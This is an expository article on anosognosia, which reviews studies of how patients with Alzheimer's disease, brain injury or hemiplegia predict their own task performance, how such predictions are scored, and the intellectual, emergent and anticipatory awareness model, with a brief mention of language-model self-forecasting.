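# Predicting one's own performance before a task: anticipatory and emergent awareness of deficits in patients and language models

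## Asking for a prediction, then giving the test

Anosognosia is unawareness, or reduced awareness, of one's own deficit after brain damage or a disease such as dementia. Joseph Babinski coined the word for patients who denied that a stroke had paralysed one side of their body, and clinicians have since described similar unawareness of lost memory and other mental abilities. In *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury*, Sigala, Cobandag and colleagues (2026) report that anosognosia affects 30 to 50% of patients with moderate to severe traumatic brain injury. This matters in practice because a patient who expects no trouble with memory has little reason to keep a notebook.

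Clinicians measure anosognosia in two main ways, according to *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2021). One is to give the same questionnaire to the patient and a relative and compare their answers. The other is to ask the patient to predict how well they will do on a task, and then give them the task.

In a session of the second sort, an examiner might tell a patient with early Alzheimer's disease that she will hear twelve words, and ask how many she will be able to repeat. She says ten. The examiner reads the list and she recalls six. Before telling her the score, the examiner asks how many she thinks she got, and she says seven. The examiner then tells her there will be another list of the same length and asks her to predict her score again. This time she says six.

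Her first answer, ten, is a prediction, an estimate given before the attempt. The seven is a postdiction, an estimate given after the attempt but before she knows the result. The final six is another prediction, because she has not yet heard the list it concerns, though she can now base it on some experience. Some researchers also ask between study and recall, after the patient has heard the words but before she tries to produce them. *Metamemory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease*, a systematic review by Brandt, de Carvalho and colleagues (2018), describes studies that ask at each of these points. An error means something different at each one. A patient may make a wrong prediction before hearing the list because she has the wrong idea of the task, but that cannot easily explain a wrong postdiction.

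The patient's expectations for this list may also differ from her general beliefs about her memory. Offline awareness is the stored belief about one's abilities, while online awareness arises just before or during a particular task. Schmitter-Edgecombe and Seelye (2011), in *Predictions of verbal episodic memory in persons with Alzheimer's disease*, measured both in 20 patients and 20 older people without the disease. For the offline measure, they compared each participant's ratings of everyday memory failures with those of someone who knew the participant well. For the online measure, they asked for one prediction before a word list and another after it.

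The distinction between stored and task-bound awareness comes from a model that Toglia and Kirk published in 2000, but not everyone defines it the same way. The review *Neural Correlates of Impaired Self-awareness of Deficits after Acquired Brain Injury* reserves "online" for awareness during the task and counts reflection before or after it as offline. By that definition, our patient's prediction of "ten" is offline, as is her general opinion of her memory. The wider definition, which counts predictions as online, suits prediction studies better because it separates her prediction from her general opinion and leaves open whether they agree.

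A 1989 model divides awareness more finely. Intellectual awareness is knowing, outside any task, that one has a particular deficit. Emergent awareness is noticing a difficulty or error while it is happening. Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing, before a task, that a deficit will cause difficulty in it. The patient's first prediction is evidence about her anticipatory awareness. If she stopped halfway through the list and said she was forgetting the words, that would be emergent awareness, and she might show it even if her prediction had been far too optimistic.

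### Scoring the gap

The simplest score is the difference: the patient predicted ten, recalled six, and so overpredicted by four words. Some researchers, among them several who tested the 1989 model in the 2000s, turn the difference into a percentage of the prediction:

percentage score = ((prediction − performance) / prediction) × 100

For this patient, the score is ((10 − 6) / 10) × 100, or 40%. A score of zero means the prediction was exactly right, a positive score means the patient did worse than predicted (overprediction), and a negative score means the patient did better (underprediction).

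The formula weights underprediction more heavily than overprediction. A patient who predicts 8 words and recalls 4 gets +50%, while one who predicts 4 and recalls 8 gets −100%, although both were wrong by four words. The mean of these two scores is −25%, which suggests that the patients underrate themselves overall, even though their errors cancel. The score cannot rise above +100%, which a patient reaches by recalling nothing, but it can fall far below −100%. Someone who predicts one word and recalls all twelve gets −1,100%. A few patients who underpredict can therefore hide overprediction in the rest of the group. The score is undefined when a patient predicts zero.

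Even among overpredictors, the percentage depends on the size of the prediction. A miss of four words gives 33% for someone who predicts 12 and recalls 8, but 80% for someone who predicts 5 and recalls 1. Dividing by the length of the list would fix both problems, since a miss of four words out of twelve would then count as 33 points in either direction. The score would still not be a pure measure of awareness. Trosset and Kaszniak (1996), in *Measures of deficit unawareness for predicted performance experiments*, examined this problem in an influential earlier study of dementia. They argued that the study's design could remove several influences that get mixed up with unawareness, but that its scoring method had limitations, and they proposed a different measure.

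### A forecast for every task

If a person forecasts a single number for a whole list, an examiner can learn only whether it was too high or too low. The examiner learns more when the person gives a separate forecast for each of several tasks, such as a probability of success between 0 and 100%. These forecasts have three properties that can vary independently.

Average overprediction is the mean predicted success minus the actual success rate. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. It can be measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. A well-calibrated person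 succeeds on about seven in ten of the tasks to which they give a 70% chance of success.

Suppose that someone attempts ten yes-or-no tasks and succeeds at five, after making these forecasts:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success (%) | 90 | 90 | 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Succeeded? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

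The forecasts add up to 500, so their mean is 50%, the same as the success rate, and average overprediction is zero. But the forecasts don't help predict which tasks will succeed. Five successes and five failures make 25 success-failure pairs. The success has the higher forecast in ten pairs, the lower in ten, and the same forecast in five. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (10 + 2.5) / 25 = 0.5. Calibration is also poor, because one of the two tasks rated at 90% succeeded and so did one of the two rated at 10%.

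A second person attempts the same tasks with the same results:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success (%) | 99 | 85 | 80 | 98 | 97 | 75 | 70 | 96 | 95 | 65 |
| Succeeded? | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The second person's forecasts are all well above her 50% success rate. They average 86%, so she overpredicts by 36 percentage points. But her lowest forecast for a success (95%) is higher than her highest forecast for a failure (85%), so the success has the higher forecast in all 25 pairs and the AUROC is 1.0. Her calibration is bad, since she failed all five tasks she rated between 65 and 85%. She looks more overconfident on average than the first person, but she is much easier to help. If she asked for assistance whenever her confidence was below 90%, she would ask on every task she was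 going to fail and no others. No such rule would work for the first person.

Someone can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between the tasks they will pass and the tasks they will fail. If they passed five of ten tasks after predicting a 50% chance of passing each one, they would have no average overprediction and perfect calibration, but an AUROC of 0.5.

Terms vary between fields. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call discrimination "sensitivity" and the general level of confidence "bias". Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, often use "calibration" for the match between the two averages, so the first person above would count as calibrated. They also describe the stricter test, a graph of accuracy against stated confidence on which perfect calibration is a diagonal line and overconfidence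 lies below it. Drawing such a graph reliably takes far more than ten tasks. Average overprediction and AUROC need fewer, and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) uses these two measures to assess language models' forecasts on coding tasks.

Patients can misjudge both how many items they will get right and which ones. Bastin and colleagues tested 44 people with mild cognitive impairment, a memory decline that often precedes Alzheimer's disease, and followed them for up to four years. Participants studied 20 word pairs, then saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. When they could not, they predicted whether they would recognise it later among five words. The 23 patients who later developed Alzheimer's disease overestimated how many words they would recognise, and their predictions for individual words were no better than chance.

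The chance-level ranking by patients who later developed Alzheimer's disease may reflect their memory loss as well as a failure to monitor it. Poor performance can itself lower discrimination, as Fleming and Lau, and Pournaghdali and colleagues, point out. A person who is only guessing gets some answers right by luck and cannot foresee which ones. These patients had the weakest memories in the study, scoring 0.36 on a separate recognition test, against 0.57 for the other patients and 0.73 for healthy participants.

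### Other reasons for a wrong prediction

People need some idea of how hard a task is to predict their score, and most have never tried to repeat a list of twelve words. De Oliveira, Cachioni and colleagues (2015), in *Relationships between episodic memory performance prediction and sociodemographic variables*, treat a prediction as a judgement of both the task's difficulty and one's own ability. Drawing on earlier studies, they suggest that older people who overpredict are more often wrong about the difficulty than about their ability.

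Their own data showed the opposite. They asked 359 older adults in São Paulo how many of ten pictures they would remember after looking at them for 30 seconds. The average prediction was 5.0 and the average recall was 7.6. By then, participants had already named the pictures and tried to recall them once, which the question did not mention. They averaged 5.7 on that first try, so the predictions look far too low for the later trial but about right for the first. People's predictions were also almost unrelated to their scores (a rank correlation of 0.11). Many participants answered "five", perhaps picking the middle of the scale because they could not answer the question.

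An examiner can unintentionally influence a prediction by mentioning a number. Learners first asked whether they will score above or below 80% predict higher scores than learners asked about 20%, though both groups recall equally well. An instruction such as "most people remember about half" could have the same effect on a patient. This risk is easy to exaggerate, though. In *Memory Prediction Accuracy in Younger and Older Adults*, Woo, Schmitter-Edgecombe and Fancher (2007) gave some participants the midpoint as a reference, some an accurate figure and some no figure. Older adults adjusted their predictions to the demands of the task in all three conditions.

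Healthy people also tend to overestimate how well they will do. Brandt and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Galeone's group gave three lists of ten words to 15 people with mild Alzheimer's disease, 25 with mild cognitive impairment and 21 healthy older people. On the first list, the healthy participants overpredicted too. By the third, their predictions were almost exact, although the examiner had given no explicit feedback, while both groups of patients were still overpredicting. An examiner who had tested only patients, and only once, could not have known how much of their error was normal.

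Healthy people can wrongly predict success more often than patients do. *The role of metamemory on cognitive complaints in cancer patients* compared three groups of 30 people, who said yes or no to whether they would recall each of 20 items. The healthy group wrongly said yes to 3.7 items on average, while the cancer patients who complained of cognitive problems did so for 1.6. Neither group overpredicted its total recall, and the healthy participants said yes to 11 items but recalled 13. A high count of these errors therefore can't show a deficit in awareness unless it is compared with the count for people without the deficit.

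A prediction study needs a comparison group of similar age and education that hears the same instructions before the same task. Whatever makes everyone overpredict then affects both groups, so only the patients' error beyond the comparison group's can count as evidence of anosognosia.

Even the surplus is ambiguous when the groups differ in how well they perform. In a study by Souchay's group, which Brandt and colleagues also review, patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy participants predicted that they would recall the same number of words. The patients then recalled fewer than they had predicted and the healthy participants recalled more, so the whole difference in error came from the recall scores. The patients may have been judging themselves by the memory they used to have, or both groups may have named a middling number, as many of the participants in São Paulo did. A single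 prediction cannot distinguish between these explanations. An examiner can learn more by changing the task and checking whether the prediction changes too, as it did among the healthy older adults whom Woo and colleagues tested, or by asking again once the patient has tried a list.

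## 1986 to 1989: the first patient studies and the three kinds of awareness

Psychologists were testing people's judgements of their own memory long before they asked patients with brain damage for predictions. In 1965, J. T. Hart published experiments on the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer but cannot recall it. He asked healthy people general-knowledge questions. When they could not answer, they judged whether they would recognise the answer, and Hart then gave them a recognition test. They recognised more of the answers they had expected to recognise than of the others. They could not have done this just by noticing whether an answer came to mind, because they judged only the questions they had failed. Bastin and colleagues later used a version of this task with their patients.

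Researchers later collected judgements at other points. According to *Functional Cognitive Disorders (FCD)*, people make ease-of-learning judgements before studying the material and judgements of learning afterwards. A patient who expects to recall ten words from a list she has not yet heard is making something like an ease-of-learning judgement, but about the whole list. Cosentino and Stern (2005), in *Metacognitive Theory and Assessment in Dementia*, explain that researchers score feeling-of-knowing and judgement-of-learning tasks by correlating a person's judgements with the results, item by item. This measures discrimination, which a single prediction for a whole list cannot do.

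In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished two processes that people apply to their own memory, monitoring and control. Cosentino and Stern describe monitoring as how people evaluate their knowledge and performance. Control is what people do in response, such as studying for longer, trying another strategy or deciding whether to offer an answer. A prediction tests monitoring, so a patient who predicts her score correctly might still fail at control, for example by not writing things down in a notebook. An accurate prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that she will cope any better in daily life.

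### Poor memory is not enough

In 1986, Daniel Schacter and three colleagues gave patients with Alzheimer's disease a categorised list, in which the words belong to groups such as animals or tools, and asked how many words they would recall. *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) reports that the patients "grossly overpredicted" compared with a control group. Patients whose memory problems came from a head injury, or from a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery (a small vessel near the frontal lobes), did not overpredict.

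If poor memory were enough to cause overprediction, all three groups of patients should have overpredicted. But this argument depends on how closely the groups' memory loss matched, because the group with the worst recall can overpredict most even if its predictions are no higher than the others', as in the study by Souchay's group. McGlynn and Schacter give no scores for the 1986 study, so milder memory loss in the other two groups could explain why they did not overpredict.

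Another experiment from the same year makes this explanation less likely. Shimamura and Squire gave feeling-of-knowing tasks to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder associated with alcoholism. These patients were less accurate than the control group at judging which answers they would recognise, both for facts learned before the experiment and for new material. Other patients with amnesia, who had no signs of frontal-lobe damage, judged as accurately as healthy people. The score depended on which answers the patients expected to recognise, so they could not do well merely by making low predictions.

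Many people with severe amnesia also describe it accurately when someone asks. McGlynn and Schacter compare two patients with severe amnesia whom they had studied with Elizabeth Glisky. The first, a man with a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, admitted at most to a slight memory problem for about a year and a half, and insisted that he could go back to his management job if he took notes. The second, a woman, had amnesia from encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and no signs of frontal damage. She and her husband rated her memory almost identically. The man rated his own memory far higher than his wife did, although he judged her memory accurately.

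The researchers then had the man predict his recall of lists of words and actions, and discussed the errors with him after each test. At first he predicted that he would recall more than he did, so not everyone with that diagnosis predicts as accurately as the 1986 aneurysm group did. With extensive practice his predictions became more realistic, but he generally did not apply what he had learned to specific situations, especially at work.

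Frontal lobe damage may distinguish patients who are unaware of their amnesia from those who know about it. In 1985, Vilkki described five patients with severe memory disorders after this kind of aneurysm. The three who were unaware of their memory problems had frontal damage, and the two who were fully aware had none. The association is imperfect, though. Alexander and Freedman found four unaware patients whose brain scans showed no frontal damage, although their behaviour suggested it. Conversely, K.C., a head-injured man, had massive damage to his left frontal lobe but was often well aware of his amnesia. Schacter (1990), in *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness*, suggests that the relatively healthy right side may have helped him.

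### Why a patient might expect too much

Many severely amnesic patients know about their condition, so McGlynn and Schacter rejected the idea that patients with amnesia are unaware of it simply because they forget that they forget. But memory loss may prolong unawareness in a patient who already has it. Schacter recalls two rounds of golf with a man in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease who was only dimly aware of his memory problem. After one hole, Schacter asked him where he had just hit his putts. The man could not say, and in a shocked voice he concluded that his memory must be "a complete mess". Several minutes later, when he had forgotten the incident, he said that he had only a slight problem and that it was nothing to worry about. *The Petrified Self 10 Years After* describes a similar pattern in later prediction studies, in which the estimates of patients with Alzheimer's disease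 improved after a test but worsened again within an hour.

The golfer's second answer may have described the memory he used to have. Schacter suggested that when someone asks a patient about his memory, the strongest response may be the one that was true before his illness. Frontal damage makes it harder to suppress a strong but inappropriate response and harder to tell whether information concerns the past or the present. A patient with both difficulties would report that his memory was normal. Schacter knew of no study that had tested this idea.

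An outdated self-image could also explain why some patients judge other people better than themselves. In 1985, Reisberg and colleagues found that people with Alzheimer's disease could still judge their spouses' mental abilities after they had stopped recognizing their own decline. Reisberg's group inferred that the patients were defending themselves against a painful truth. McGlynn and Schacter replied that old information would produce the same result, because only the patient's memory had changed. The same reasoning fits the man with the aneurysm, who was right about his wife but wrong about himself.

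Some patients may still be in denial, which would make a high prediction misleading in another way, since they might privately expect to do badly. *Impaired Self-Awareness and Denial During the Postacute Phases* (2020) suggests that clinicians look at how patients react when told about a deficit. Patients who are unaware of it tend to seem indifferent or perplexed, while those in denial are more likely to become angry or try to end the conversation.

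Schacter also considered a failure of monitoring. Perhaps a system in the frontal lobes detects memory failures as they happen, and the damage has either disabled it or cut it off from memory. He proposed to find out which by checking whether unaware patients notice their other mistakes. If they miss only memory failures, the system has probably lost its connection to memory, but if they miss mistakes of every kind, the system itself is probably at fault.

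An outdated self-image and a failure of monitoring could lead to the same wrong prediction. Two patients might each predict that they will recall ten words, then get stuck after four. The patient with the outdated self-image might notice that he is stuck, while the one who cannot monitor his memory might never notice a problem. To tell them apart, an examiner has to find out what each patient notices during the task.

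### Intellectual, emergent and anticipatory awareness

*Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation* (Crosson, Barco and colleagues, 1989) proposed a model for practical use, in which the distinction between foreseeing a failure and noticing it is central. Postacute rehabilitation follows the initial hospital treatment and often aims to get people back to work. Staff in these programmes had come to see unawareness as a major obstacle that they could not always remove. In 1986, Fordyce and Roueche reported on 28 patients in a programme that tried to increase awareness through education, videotapes and feedback. Eleven agreed with the staff about their abilities from the start. Of the 17 who had overrated themselves, nine moved closer to the staff's view, but the other eight moved further away and became more distressed. Therapists therefore needed ways to help patients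 whose awareness might never improve.

Crosson and colleagues distinguished intellectual awareness, which is knowing about a deficit, from emergent awareness, which is noticing a problem as it happens, and anticipatory awareness, which is foreseeing one. *Emotional Status in Relation to Metacognitive Self-Awareness and Level of Functional Disability* explains that, in this model, intellectual awareness includes understanding what the deficit means for everyday life.

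They arranged these abilities in a pyramid, with intellectual awareness at the base and anticipatory awareness at the top. They argued that a patient cannot recognise a problem as it happens unless she already knows, at some level, that she has it. To foresee the problem, she must both know about it and be able to recognise it when it happens, since otherwise she would not know what to expect or when.

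The pyramid implies that patients need intellectual awareness to have emergent awareness. How convincing this is depends on what counts as recognising a problem. In 1983, Hackler and Tobis described young adults with head injuries who often fell. When staff asked, many agreed that they had fallen but didn't know why, and they apparently did not realise that they had a serious balance problem. If emergent awareness means recognising that poor balance caused a fall, these patients lacked it because they did not know about their deficit. But if noticing the fall is enough, they had emergent awareness without intellectual awareness.

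Sudden memory loss raises a similar difficulty. Schacter cites a man who lost his memory in the bath and asked whether he was going mad, because he couldn't remember anything. He could not have known about the deficit beforehand because it had just begun. The pyramid fits his case only if a person can learn of a deficit at the moment of noticing a failure.

### Matching the compensation to the patient

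A compensation is anything that helps a patient work around a deficit, such as a notebook or a reminder from a relative. Crosson and colleagues classified compensations into four types by what triggers them, so a notebook can belong to any of the four, depending on what leads the patient to use it.

| Compensation | What triggers it | Awareness the patient needs |
|---|---|---|
| External | Another person, or a change to the patient's surroundings | None |
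| Situational | A certain kind of situation, every time it arises | Intellectual |
| Recognition | The patient notices that a problem is occurring | Intellectual and emergent |
| Anticipatory | The patient expects a problem | Intellectual, emergent and anticipatory |

Suppose a woman has a poor memory after a head injury. A receptionist calls on Monday to offer her a dental appointment at three o'clock on Thursday, and she accepts.

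If she has no intellectual awareness, she believes that her memory is fine and sees no reason to write the time down or to open a diary that a therapist gives her. She needs an external compensation, which means that someone else has to realise she needs help. Her husband might put the appointment on the kitchen calendar and remind her on Thursday after lunch, or the dentist's office might call her that morning.

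If she has only intellectual awareness, she can tell people that her memory has been bad since the accident. But she does not notice during the call that she is losing the details, and she does not expect to forget them by Thursday. A therapist can teach her a situational compensation, which is to write down every appointment as soon as she makes it and check her diary at every meal. She does not have to judge whether she will forget an appointment, because she follows the rule every time. She will write down some things she would have remembered anyway, but that takes little effort. Making the rule a habit is harder, because she must remember to follow it.

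If she also has emergent awareness, she may realise before the call ends that she has already forgotten the day of the appointment, ask the receptionist to repeat it, and write it down. This is a recognition compensation, and it works only when she notices the problem in time. People often forget appointments without any warning. If she remembers the details until she hangs up but forgets them on Tuesday, she may not notice until the receptionist rings on Thursday to ask where she is. For this kind of problem, even a patient with good emergent awareness may do better with the rule about writing everything down.

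If she also has anticipatory awareness, she expects during the call that she will forget by Thursday, and sets an alarm. She doesn't need one for lunch on Wednesday, because her sister is picking her up. Anticipatory compensation lets her make the effort only when she needs to, and prepare for situations that no therapist has given her a rule for.

A patient who can use one of these compensations can also use those that need less awareness, so the therapist needs to find the highest level she has reached. If the therapist overestimates her awareness and relies on her to set alarms, the patient will miss appointments. If the therapist underestimates it, the patient's husband will keep managing a diary that she could manage herself.

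A prediction before a word list cannot show which level of awareness she has reached. If she predicts four words and recalls four, she may have foreseen how this list would go, or she may have named a low number because she knows that her memory is bad. Intellectual awareness would be enough for the low number, but not for knowing which appointments she was likely to forget. To use anticipatory compensations selectively, she needs to distinguish the tasks she is likely to fail from those she can manage. An examiner could test this by asking for separate predictions for several everyday tasks.

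A wrong prediction is ambiguous too. If she predicts ten words and recalls four, she may not know that her memory is poor, or she may know it but fail to apply that knowledge to the list. In the first case she needs external help, while in the second she could learn to write everything down. The examiner can begin to tell the two apart by asking about her memory outside the task. The examiner can also check for emergent awareness by noting whether she remarks on her difficulty while trying to recall the words.

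Crosson and colleagues based their scheme for therapists on clinical experience and did not test whether the three kinds of awareness depend on one another in this order. The scheme could be useful even if they do not. If a patient never notices her mistakes, her therapist has good reason to choose a compensation that does not rely on noticing them, whatever else the patient can do. But the order matters if the therapist wants to infer one ability from another, for example by assuming that a patient who cannot describe her deficit will not notice its effects either. In the 2000s, researchers began to test the order by measuring all three kinds of awareness in the same patients and looking for people who had a higher kind without a lower one.

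## The 1990s to 2011: paralysed patients asked what they can do

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, usually caused by a stroke on the opposite side of the brain. In anosognosia for hemiplegia, a patient whose left arm is paralysed says that she can raise it, clap her hands or deal cards, and she may go on saying so after trying and failing. Clinicians see the condition mostly after damage to the right hemisphere. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) gives estimates of its frequency from 15% to 54%, depending on how researchers test for it. The condition often fades within a few weeks.

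Ordinary optimism, or not knowing how hard a word list is, can inflate a patient's prediction of how many words they will recall. Neither can explain why a woman with a completely paralysed arm expects to clap, because she knows from a lifetime of clapping what it involves, and she will certainly fail. Paralysed patients without anosognosia rarely make this mistake. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) included 12 of them as a comparison group, and all 12 knew which actions they could no longer do. Because the comparison group made so little error, a confident prediction about movement is much better evidence of anosognosia than a confident prediction in a memory test.

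Examiners usually also include one-handed actions, such as combing hair, which a patient can still do with her good hand. An aware patient predicts that she will succeed at these and fail at the two-handed ones. The 12 patients with anosognosia whom Moro and colleagues tested said that they could do both kinds without any problem. Their predictions therefore did not separate successes from failures, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.5.

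The examiner still has to watch the patient attempt the task, because a prediction that seems wrong may be correct. In *Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments*, Aimola Davies, White and Davies (2010) describe a man with a completely paralysed right side who said he could tie a handkerchief to a ring. They had classified this as a two-handed task, but he promptly did it with his left hand.

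### Admitting the paralysis but expecting to tie a knot

Berti, Làdavas and Della Corte (1996), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia, neglect dyslexia, and drawing neglect*, studied 34 people whose left side was completely paralysed after damage to the right hemisphere. The examiner asked patients why they were in hospital and whether they could move their left arm. If they denied any problem, the examiner asked them to touch his hand with that arm, and then asked whether they had done so. Patients also rated from 0 to 10 how well they could perform various actions. Nine of the 34 had anosognosia. Unawareness of a paralysed arm and of a paralysed leg could occur separately, so a patient may have intellectual awareness of one and not the other.

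Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, tested 64 stroke patients, 42 of them with right-hemisphere damage. Patients rated how well they could now do one-sided and two-sided tasks compared with their normal ability, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (as well as usual). They explained how they would manage the tasks they had overrated, attempted three two-handed tasks, and then rated themselves again. They also estimated their scores on tests of verbal fluency and short-term memory. They did not generally overestimate these scores, so a general tendency to boast cannot explain the results.

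Of the 42 patients with right-hemisphere damage, 12 were unaware that their arm was paralysed, but 22 were unaware of how paralysis affected everyday activities. At least ten therefore overlooked these effects without denying the paralysis. Some may have been right about particular activities, since people can learn to eat and dress with one hand. But several patients who admitted the paralysis still overrated their ability to tie a knot, clap or shuffle cards. *A diagnostic test of unawareness of bilateral motor task abilities in anosognosia* (Nimmo-Smith, Marcel and Tegner, 2005) reports that unawareness of the effects lasts longer than unawareness of the paralysis itself.

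Aimola Davies and colleagues describe an extreme case that House and Hodges published in 1988. Six months after a stroke, an examiner showed an 89-year-old woman that her left arm was completely paralysed and her left leg nearly so. She then rated the strength of the arm at zero out of ten and the leg at two. Although she could not leave her wheelchair, she insisted that she could walk upstairs unaided if the staff would let her.

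Patients like her fit the pyramid of Crosson and colleagues, because they know about the deficit but do not foresee its effects. This woman may have lacked full intellectual awareness, since she did not understand what the paralysis meant for everyday life. Even so, her case is consistent with the pyramid's order, because she also lacked foresight.

The wording of the question can also change a patient's answer. Marcel and colleagues asked patients how well they could tie a knot in their present state, and how well the examiner could tie one if he were in that state. Some patients rated themselves high but the examiner low. An outdated self-image, which Schacter had proposed as a cause of unawareness, cannot easily explain this, because a patient needs to know her present condition to predict correctly that it would stop the examiner from tying a knot. The finding is uncertain because Berti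 and colleagues used a similar method and found no difference between the two forms of the question.

Patients might also give high ratings out of bravado, since a wrong rating has no consequences for them. In 1995, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran addressed this by offering patients a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed task with a better reward. Patients who denied their paralysis tended to choose the two-handed task. A patient who privately expected to fail at it would have had a reason to choose the one-handed task and take the smaller reward.

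In a later test that Beccherle and colleagues describe, patients looked at pairs of drawings, one of a one-handed task and the other of a two-handed task. They judged how complex the actions were as well as healthy people did. But when they had to say which action would be easier for them in their current condition, 31% of the 73 patients showed a distorted view of their own abilities.

### Feeling a movement that did not happen

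Failing to move a paralysed limb does not always correct a patient's belief that they can move it, because some patients report that the limb moved. *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* followed 29 patients soon after a right-hemisphere stroke. They claimed to have moved in 31% of attempts with one side and 50% of attempts with both. The same patient might make the claim on one attempt and not on another.

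The motor-prediction account explains such claims as a failure in how the brain monitors movement. When a person decides to raise her arm, her brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what the movement will feel like. A mechanism called the comparator checks this prediction against feedback from the arm. If the arm is paralysed, the two do not match, and she notices that it has not moved. But if the stroke has also damaged the comparator, nothing corrects the prediction, and she feels the movement her brain predicted.

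Kenneth Heilman proposed that the fault lies earlier, in the intention to move. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) explain in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* that, in his view, a patient who does not try to move does not expect movement, so there is no mismatch for her to discover. Both theories can explain why a patient fails to notice her paralysis, but only the theory in which the intention is intact readily explains why she would feel the arm move.

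Muscle recordings have produced mixed results. Gold's group, cited by Moro and colleagues, found that at least some patients with anosognosia did not try to contract their muscles when asked to move the weak arm. Another patient did tense muscles near her left shoulder, although she could not reach with that arm.

A 2008 experiment by Fotopoulou and colleagues more clearly supports the idea that these patients still intend to move. They hid the patient's paralysed left arm and positioned a lifelike rubber arm so that it looked like her own. On some trials they asked her to raise her arm, and on others they told her that an examiner would lift it. The rubber arm then either moved or stayed still, and she had to say which. Patients with anosognosia judged accurately except when they had intended to move the arm themselves. On those trials they often said that a motionless arm had moved.

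Two-handed coupling experiments test the intention to move without relying on what patients say. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, each movement distorts the other and the lines become oval. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (Garbarini and Pia, 2013) reviews experiments in which the hand that should draw circles is paralysed. When patients with anosognosia drew lines with their good hand and tried to draw circles with the paralysed one, the lines became oval, as if both hands were moving. Paralysed patients without anosognosia did not show this effect.

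A similar effect appears in the timing of movements. Healthy people reach more slowly for a large, near target when their other hand is reaching for a small, distant one. Patients with anosognosia slowed down in the same way when they meant to reach for the small, distant target with their paralysed hand, but paralysed patients without anosognosia did not.

These results make it unlikely that patients merely invent a story when the examiner questions them, but they do not show that the comparator is damaged. Patients who know an arm is paralysed may not seriously try to move it, which would explain why their good hand was unaffected. Garbarini and Pia also describe amputees who vividly feel themselves moving a missing arm. Their remaining hand shows the same coupling, but they know the arm is gone. A person can therefore plan a movement, and even feel it, without forming a false belief about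 the limb, so something else must prevent patients with anosognosia from correcting the impression that they moved.

Damage outside the motor system may contribute to anosognosia. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues studied 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and linked anosognosia to disconnections in three networks (*Anosognosia for Hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, 2019). The first is involved in planning movement, the second is the limbic system, which has a role in emotion and memory, and the third directs attention to important events.

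The motor-prediction account suggests that noticing a deficit comes before knowing about it, unlike in the pyramid. A newly paralysed person might first learn of her paralysis by trying to move and noticing that she can't. If the comparator is broken, she can't learn of it this way, but a doctor could still tell her. She could then correctly predict that she will be unable to clap, without needing to notice anything during an attempt.

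Marcel and colleagues blindfolded patients, asked them to raise each limb, and then asked how far it had moved. Some patients acknowledged their paralysis in the interview but failed to notice that a limb had not moved. This is consistent with the pyramid, in which intellectual awareness comes first. Others noticed the failure but denied the paralysis in the interview, which is inconsistent with the pyramid if intellectual awareness means a lasting belief about the deficit.

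### Acting as if they knew

Some patients deny their paralysis but behave as if they knew about it, which researchers call implicit awareness. Moro and colleagues tested for it with five large objects, including a basin and a tea-tray with six glasses on it. A person can keep such a tray level by lifting it with a hand at each end or with one hand under the middle. The examiner asked patients how many hands they would use, and those with anosognosia said two. When they then picked up the object, the researchers measured where they put their good right hand, on a scale where 0% was the object's far right end and 50% was its centre.

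A patient who expected her left hand to help should have grasped the right end, and two of the 12 did so with every object. Five others shifted their grip towards the centre, to between 25% and 40% on average. The remaining five shifted mainly for the umbrella or the long wooden rod, which may only mean that a long object drew their attention to the left. Many of these patients had neglect, a tendency to ignore the left side of space, which might have led them to grasp the right end, but five comparison patients with neglect but no anosognosia all held the objects near the middle.

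A 73-year-old man showed the reverse pattern. In the interview he acknowledged his paralysis almost completely, scoring 1 out of 23 on a scale of unawareness. But he wrongly predicted that he would use both hands for every object, and he gripped the tray, the basin and the saucepan in the wrong place, by the right end. Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) also compared what 30 patients said with how they performed two-handed tasks and, according to Moro and colleagues, found dissociations in both directions.

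The five patients who shifted their grip are hard to reconcile with the pyramid, because they adjusted before anything had gone wrong, and Crosson and colleagues held that a patient needs all three kinds of awareness to compensate in advance. The pyramid may concern only what patients can report, or these patients may have shifted their grip out of habit. Moro and colleagues tested their patients an average of 75 days after the stroke, by which time they had presumably picked up many things with one hand.

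In a 2007 experiment by Nardone's group, words related to paralysis appeared as distractions during an attention task. *Implicit Selective Attention* reports that these words slowed the responses of patients with anosognosia, while neutral words did not. Paralysed patients who knew about their condition responded faster when the words related to paralysis appeared. Habit does not explain these results, which suggest that some information about the paralysis affects patients with anosognosia even when they deny being paralysed.

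### Conceding failure during the attempt

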